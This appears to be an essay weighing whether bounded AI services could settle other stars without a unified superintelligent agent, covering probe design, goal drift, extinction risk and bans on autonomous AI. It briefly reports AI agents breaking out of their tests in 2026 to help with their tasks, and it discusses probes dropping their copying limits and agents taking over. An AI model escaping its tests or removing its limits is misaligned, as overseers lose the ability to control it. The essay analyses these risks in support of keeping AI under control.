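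A starship can still be a service if its client sets the limits before launch. Freitas's starship, for example, lands its seed on a small moon of a giant planet. Thirteen types of robot, including miners, chemists and assemblers, then spend 500 years expanding the seed into a 346,000-ton factory, while balloons collect fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The factory takes another 500 years to build one new starship. Without first growing into a factory, the seed would need 390,000 years to build one.

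Settling other stars takes considerable intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg say the design needs only "basic AI", but Freitas wanted computers at least ten times as complex as those on an earlier starship design, which already had to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition". Freitas's computers would have to choose a moon, plan production for a thousand years, and deal with emergencies. None of these tasks requires a goal that continues after the new starship departs.

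Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, compare four kinds of probe:

- An Explorer carries out a scientific mission that people planned in advance.
- A Philosopher devises its own research program, and may copy itself.
- A Founder builds industry or habitats for settlers.
- An Ambassador talks to any aliens it meets.

"Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel" concludes that narrow AI is enough for most applications, but that a Founder, a probe that prepares a habitat, would need general abilities. Unexpected problems arise in any complicated construction project, and the probe would have to solve them safely.

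A probe can have general ability without having an open-ended goal. Hein and Baxter measure a probe's intelligence as a weighted sum of how well it would do at many goals in many environments. A Founder scores highly because it can do many things, but it could still switch itself off when the habitat is ready. Like a self-driving car, it would be an agent with a limited job, though the job is much larger and the people it serves are light-years away.

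A probe this capable might also be heavy. Hein and Baxter assume that matching a human brain takes 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second. They estimate that in the 2050s the computer would weigh about 40 tons, and its solar panels, radiators and other equipment another 220. That would use up half of the 500-ton limit. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. If Drexler is right that a machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second has at least ten times the brain's capacity, a computer matching the brain would weigh about 40 grams.

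It is hard to call a distant probe a service because nobody would be at the other star to enforce its limits. On Earth, people can cut off a system that exceeds its budget. When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026 because this helped them with their tasks, people were there to discover it. Much could also depend on one software setting, how long the probe's factory grows. By Freitas's numbers, a factory that grew for 1,000 years instead of 500 could produce three starships every two years. After 1,500 years of growth, it could use up the entire moon in 33 years.

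Engineers could make some of the limits physical. A replicator that can't make its own chips, like Borgue and Hein's, can't make more copies than its stock of chips allows. This would slow expansion but help people keep control. Engineers could also launch a separate probe from the Solar System to each star, so that no probe would need to build a starship. This would take longer than letting the probes multiply, but each probe would have less to do.

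People could also give a probe its instructions in stages. *More Recent Developments* quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's 1980 remark that a self-copying machine "can be instructed by radio to make the latest devices" after it arrives. The probe might first build only a small factory and a receiver. Researchers at home could then send better designs as they developed them, so the probe wouldn't have to carry mature technology or invent it. This works well within a few dozen light-years but would be far too slow between galaxies. It also assumes that the probe keeps following the instructions it receives.

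### Copying errors and changing goals

A probe that starts as a service might not stay one, because radiation or a manufacturing fault could alter its instructions, and its copies would inherit the change. Freitas gives each seed six memories, each holding a full description of the starship and factory in about nine trillion bits. Three stay near the factory, and robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon. When the computers need data, they compare two memories and use a third to resolve any mismatch.

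If each bit has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that at least two of three copies of a bit are wrong is about 3*p*<sup>2</sup>. With *p* at one in a billion, a single memory would contain about 9,000 errors, but comparing the three copies would leave only one chance in 37,000 of an error anywhere. The comparison wouldn't catch a mistake present in all the memories from the start. Freitas also expects faults in the machinery to build up until they disable the factory, perhaps after 5,000 years.

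Changes that come from learning are harder to prevent. For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter consider a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will earn more reward. It could rewrite the part that defines reward. They call the safety of such systems an open research question. A probe that only has to build a settlement could avoid the problem by running a fixed model.

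In 2018, Hein and Baxter thought that a fixed model would be nearly useless anywhere that didn't resemble its training data. That objection is weaker now that models that no longer change after release solve unpublished research problems, though an alien moon would be a much harder test. If the fixed model failed there, people could develop a new version at home and transmit it, as Hein and Baxter also suggest.

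The probes' route also matters. If they crossed the galaxy in hops of ten light-years, the last would be about 10,000 generations removed from the first. With a one in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed change of goals in each generation, almost every lineage would have changed by the end. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, at most a few generations separate any settlement from the original probe. They argue that this gives the settlers' behavior far less opportunity to drift and makes the project easier to control from the center.

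Even with few generations of probes, some settlements could exceed their limits. If the probes for each galaxy had a one in 1,000 chance of changing on the first step, that step alone would produce altered probes in more than 100,000 of the 116 million target galaxies. Most changes would probably break the probe or make no difference. The dangerous changes would be those that removed the limit on copying, because those probes would produce the most descendants.

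## Could a world of AI services last long enough without building a unified agent?

AI services might take 10,000 years to do what a much more productive unified agent could do in a century. The delay would be a loss in itself, and it would also give more time for a disaster to end civilization or for somebody to build the agent.

### What does a delay cost?

The direct loss from delay looks enormous at first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. Nearly all of these would be simulated minds running on computers powered by stars. If only biological humans count, the figure is still more than ten trillion a second.

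But these losses are a tiny share of what is at stake. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of a billion. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By existential risk he means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Delay also puts galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that of the roughly 20 billion galaxies we could still reach, about three a year pass beyond the range of anything we could send. By volume, the loss is one part in 5 billion each year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. The percentages are nearly the same for any spacecraft that averages at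 least 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard view that the expansion will keep accelerating, which Ord says isn't settled.

On these figures, 10,000 extra years of research would cost one part in 500,000 of what humanity could reach. The risks matter far more. Suppose that building the agent now would ruin humanity's future with probability *x*, and that civilization has a probability *s* of getting through the extra years that services need. For someone who cares only about whether expansion eventually happens, services are the better choice if

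*s* > 1 − *x*.

If the agent carried a 10% risk, civilization would need more than a 90% chance of surviving the wait.

People alive today would judge a long delay very differently, since about 170,000 of them die every day and almost none would live to see it end. When Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence counts only their interests, it typically recommends waiting less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

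### Would civilization survive the wait?

Humanity's past survival puts a limit on how dangerous nature can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to work out how high the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes could be. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ each year, the probability of surviving *t* years is

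e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The same one-in-ten standard gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old.

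The table shows the chance of surviving a wait if the risk were as high as each bound allows.

| Length of wait | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 93% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 49% | 89% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 years | practically zero | 0.001% | 32% |

These are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, so the real risk could be much lower. A wait of 1,000 years looks fairly safe from natural disasters under any of these bounds, and a wait of 10,000 years probably is too. The figures for a million years mostly reflect how little we can infer from a 200,000-year record about a period five times as long.

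Reasoning from our own survival may be flawed, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its survival record, so a long record might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this bias and found that it is usually limited. If extinction were very likely each year, most species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to appear, which they consider implausible.

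Advanced services should reduce the natural risks further, for example by finding and deflecting asteroids. Human-made risks are the bigger worry, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave them out because our ancestors' survival is not evidence about the risk of nuclear or biological war. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, further breakthroughs will probably make weapons even more devastating, and new technology could cause disasters by accident.

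Nobody has a good estimate of these risks over thousands of years, but how they change over time matters as much as their present size. Suppose human-made risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. If it stays at that level, civilization has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. If it halves every century, civilization has at least an 87% chance of surviving this risk, however long the wait lasts.

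### The climber on the cliff

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technological stagnation is dangerous because it would prolong a risky period. According to Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he compares civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff face who will eventually tire and fall if he stops, but will reach the safety of the summit if he keeps going. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a more critical essay, explains that MacAskill expects stagnation because innovation gets harder and because people have fewer children as countries get richer.

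The comparison assumes a summit, meaning a level of technology at which civilization becomes much safer. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers one reason to expect this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in his model, larger economies face a higher annual risk until people develop enough safety measures. But richer societies care more about survival and eventually spend heavily on safety, so faster growth can mean fewer dangerous years. For example, 100 years at a risk of 1 in 500 a year leave an 82% chance of survival, while 1,000 years at half that risk leave only 37%.

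In the same model, however, speeding up does not necessarily reduce the total risk. If faster research made each year 20 times as dangerous but shortened the period only tenfold, the total risk would increase. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also points out that in standard economic models, wealthy societies accept slower growth in exchange for safety.

MacAskill's argument applies less to comprehensive services, because they wouldn't depend on birth rates to supply researchers. Services could bring the opposite danger, because one that designs vaccines would contain much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen. Drexler acknowledges that services could give malicious people new ways to cause harm, but he hopes services will also improve detection and defense.

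People who direct research can choose the order of discoveries, and could ask for a vaccine before anyone works on the disease. Bostrom calls this "differential technology development". It is easier when a few institutions control the best services. If anyone can order research, one client can ask for a weapon even if everyone else asks for defenses.

### How long would restraint have to hold?

The civilization has to survive and also avoid building a unified agent. If the chance that somebody builds one is the same every year, a 90% chance of going 1,000 years without one requires a yearly chance below about 1 in 9,500. For 10,000 years, the yearly chance has to be below 1 in 95,000, which would make building an agent about as rare as natural extinction.

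We can't predict from history whether people could manage this. Restrictions on dangerous technology have partly worked. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them, and no country openly has a biological weapons program. But the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, and a scientist in China produced gene-edited babies in 2018 although most of his profession opposed it.

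Even 50 years without a violation would be too short a record to show that a ban could last 1,000 years. By the one-in-ten standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to extinction, that record would rule out only yearly failure rates above about 1 in 22. A rate of 1 in 50 would fit the record well, but would give the ban only about one chance in 500 million of lasting 1,000 years. A thousand years is also about 40 generations, each of which would have to keep a rule it hadn't made.

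### Pressure toward agents

Competition might produce an agent even if nobody set out to build one. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo imagines a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system, has another carry it out, and can't improve on the work of either. The company then has no reason to keep her. Ngo expects the separate systems to merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

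This could happen gradually. A company might first stop reviewing small purchases, then whole projects, and finally the annual plan. Each change would save a little time, and none would look like a decision to build a superintelligent agent.

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued more broadly that a system that acts on its own will outcompete one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person. He also argued that it will be more intelligent, because choosing actions is part of thinking and learning well. A system that decides which experiment to run, which data to study and how long to work on a problem should learn more than one that takes whatever it is given.

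The long-running agents that companies now sell fit Gwern's argument well. But the advantages he describes come from freedom of action within a task and don't obviously require a goal that never ends. A laboratory could let a system choose every experiment for a year, then review the results and decide whether to fund another year. The laboratory would get most of the benefit and lose perhaps a few weeks to the review. Ngo's company is a harder case because making money has no natural stopping point, and Drexler also singles out systems built to maximize money as especially difficult.

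Ngo also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on companies. He expects unified agents to overtake services once people can build them, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building them, since humans are generally bad at coordinating.

Drexler accepts that services would also make an agent easier to build, so more people might be able to build one. If ten organizations could build an agent and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 such organizations, it would be 63%.

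### Would people give up the important decisions?

Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. He distinguishes these from tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a one-second delay can do serious harm and AI control has clear advantages. Strategic decisions take longer, and their quality usually matters more than their speed.

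His main argument is that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options and let a person choose among them, with little loss. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct. A strategy can also include fast responses that people approved in advance. For example, the United States has spent decades planning its nuclear strategy, but under that plan it could launch an overwhelming counterattack at short notice.

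Another reason Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority is that they will want to. The one exception he allows is that more powerful people might lose trust in them and force them out. Ngo's chief executive faces a similar threat, since shareholders can replace her if a rival company does better without a human chief executive. Her wish to stay helps only if the shareholders also want a human in charge or the law requires one.

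How much Ngo's company would gain by removing its human executive depends on how long human approval takes. If each strategic choice takes the executive a week and the company makes four a year, removing the executive saves about 8% of the year. That might decide a close race, but companies could easily give it up under a rule that applied to all of them. If AI speeds up the economy until companies need a new strategy every week, the executive's decisions would take up the entire year. Companies could then start treating today's strategic decisions as tactical, and fewer decisions would be left to humans under Drexler's distinction.

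Governments are in a different position from companies. A government that gave control to an agent with open-ended goals might never get it back, so even a large advantage might not be worth the risk. Military competition could still push governments to hand over control if each believed its rivals were about to do so.

### Could services police agents?

Drexler's other answer is that a world with advanced services could defend itself against agents. He expects the services to come first, which would let people prepare before an agent existed. His preparations go roughly as follows:

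1. Competing services simulate attacks and defenses. The simulations favor the attackers' methods, but give the defenders far more resources.
2. People deploy security services based on the results, with a large margin of safety.
3. Surveillance keeps track of what potentially hostile groups could physically do.
4. The security services block threats, using the mildest measures that work.

Drexler points out that superintelligence alone doesn't make a system dominant. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, as abilities that far exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. An agent that appeared in a world that already had equally capable services would have no such advantage.

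This is a plausible reason to think that an agent built by a small group would fail to take over. It is weaker for an agent built by a government or a large company that controls many of the services itself. It also assumes that defenders with enough resources can win, which may not be true of every weapon, since a pathogen, for example, needs to get past the defenses only once. Drexler says his brief account raises more questions than it can explore.

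A security system of this kind would also barely fit the definition of a service. It would have to watch everyone, act quickly and keep working for as long as the threat lasted. People could give it a one-year term and renew it every year, but they would still rely heavily on a system that would be very risky to switch off.

Most of Drexler's plan is about living safely alongside agents, which is easier than making sure nobody ever builds one. If the goal is to keep control of the future, containing a unified agent could be enough. A civilization that wanted no such agent to exist would need stricter surveillance.

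Either kind of policing becomes harder after people settle other stars. If a settlement 100 light-years away built an agent, the news would take a century to arrive and any response would take at least another century. Ord notes that a civilization spread across galaxies would have to keep its settlements' aims compatible during the long period when trouble in one place could still spread to others. The first settlements would make extinction less likely, but each could also break the rule against building an agent. A civilization might therefore need to equip settlements with strong defenses before sending them out.

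### Aguirre's three traits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should forbid AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed those of the best humans. He would allow systems that lack one of these traits, which he calls "Tool AI". He thinks these tools could transform medicine, speed up science, and produce any beneficial technology that an agent might create.

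Aguirre proposes enforcing the rule by tracking the computing power used to train and run AI systems and setting hard limits for both. Few companies make the specialized chips, so he thinks governments could verify the limits and build some of them into the hardware. Developers of systems with all three traits would be strictly liable for harm, and the most capable systems would have to meet the toughest safety requirements.

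The rule would permit a lot of research. A system that designs proteins and runs its own experiments could be autonomous and highly intelligent as long as it did nothing else. A general adviser could know more physics than any human as long as it acted only when asked. But a service that manages a 30-year program to develop a starship engine would need all three traits. Aguirre allows people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, so a group of tools could share the work. People would then have to supply some of the autonomy, and their decisions could become a bottleneck.

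The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may already be close to Aguirre's line, since they worked for days with little guidance on something human mathematicians had failed to solve. A strict version of his rule might therefore forbid some of the best research systems of 2026.

The limits on computing power could matter even more. A civilization could still run more systems if the limits apply to each one separately, but limits on the total would also restrict research effort. In the growth model with λ at 1, progress that takes 1,000 years with a million times today's effort takes a million years with a thousand times today's effort, and by then natural extinction could be a serious risk. Under Aguirre's limits, a civilization could still reach other stars much sooner than that if doing so requires only a modest improvement in technology.

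Aguirre doesn't insist that the restriction be permanent. He says humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

### A ban with an end

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is much broader, but they don't expect it to be permanent either. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No." They think that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would get around the ban. They guess that preventing this forever would require draconian control over what people think and do.

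Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time to make people smarter. Biotechnology might produce researchers who never believed a false theory just because everyone around them did, and who could accurately predict whether an engineering project would finish on time. They hope such people could get the transition to superintelligence right on the first attempt. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and they think this is possible without rushing ahead with AI.

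The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would leave humanity with AI tools at most, so people would still do the science. Researchers with enhanced intelligence would speed it up, but if their number stayed constant and they stopped getting smarter, progress would slow again as discoveries became harder. People might still learn enough to build a crude starship. The proposal doesn't depend on that, since Yudkowsky and Soares see the ban as a way to reach superintelligence safely, not to do without it.

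Neither proposal is therefore a plan for a permanent world of services. Aguirre would allow some of the services Drexler describes and might later allow more powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid the services and look for another route.

### Strict rules and slow research

A stricter rule can make each year safer but add so many years that the total risk goes up. Suppose a loose rule lets services finish the research in 500 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody builds the agent. The chance that nobody builds it before the research is done is 61%. If a strict rule cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 but the research takes 10,000 years, that chance falls to 37%. Making the rule stricter helps only if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the research.

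This arithmetic treats building the agent as equally bad whenever it happens, which is probably wrong. Drexler thinks advanced services could help people solve the problem of controlling agents. If so, it would be much less disastrous for a rule to fail after 200 years than after five, because people would have had two centuries of help in learning to build the agent safely.
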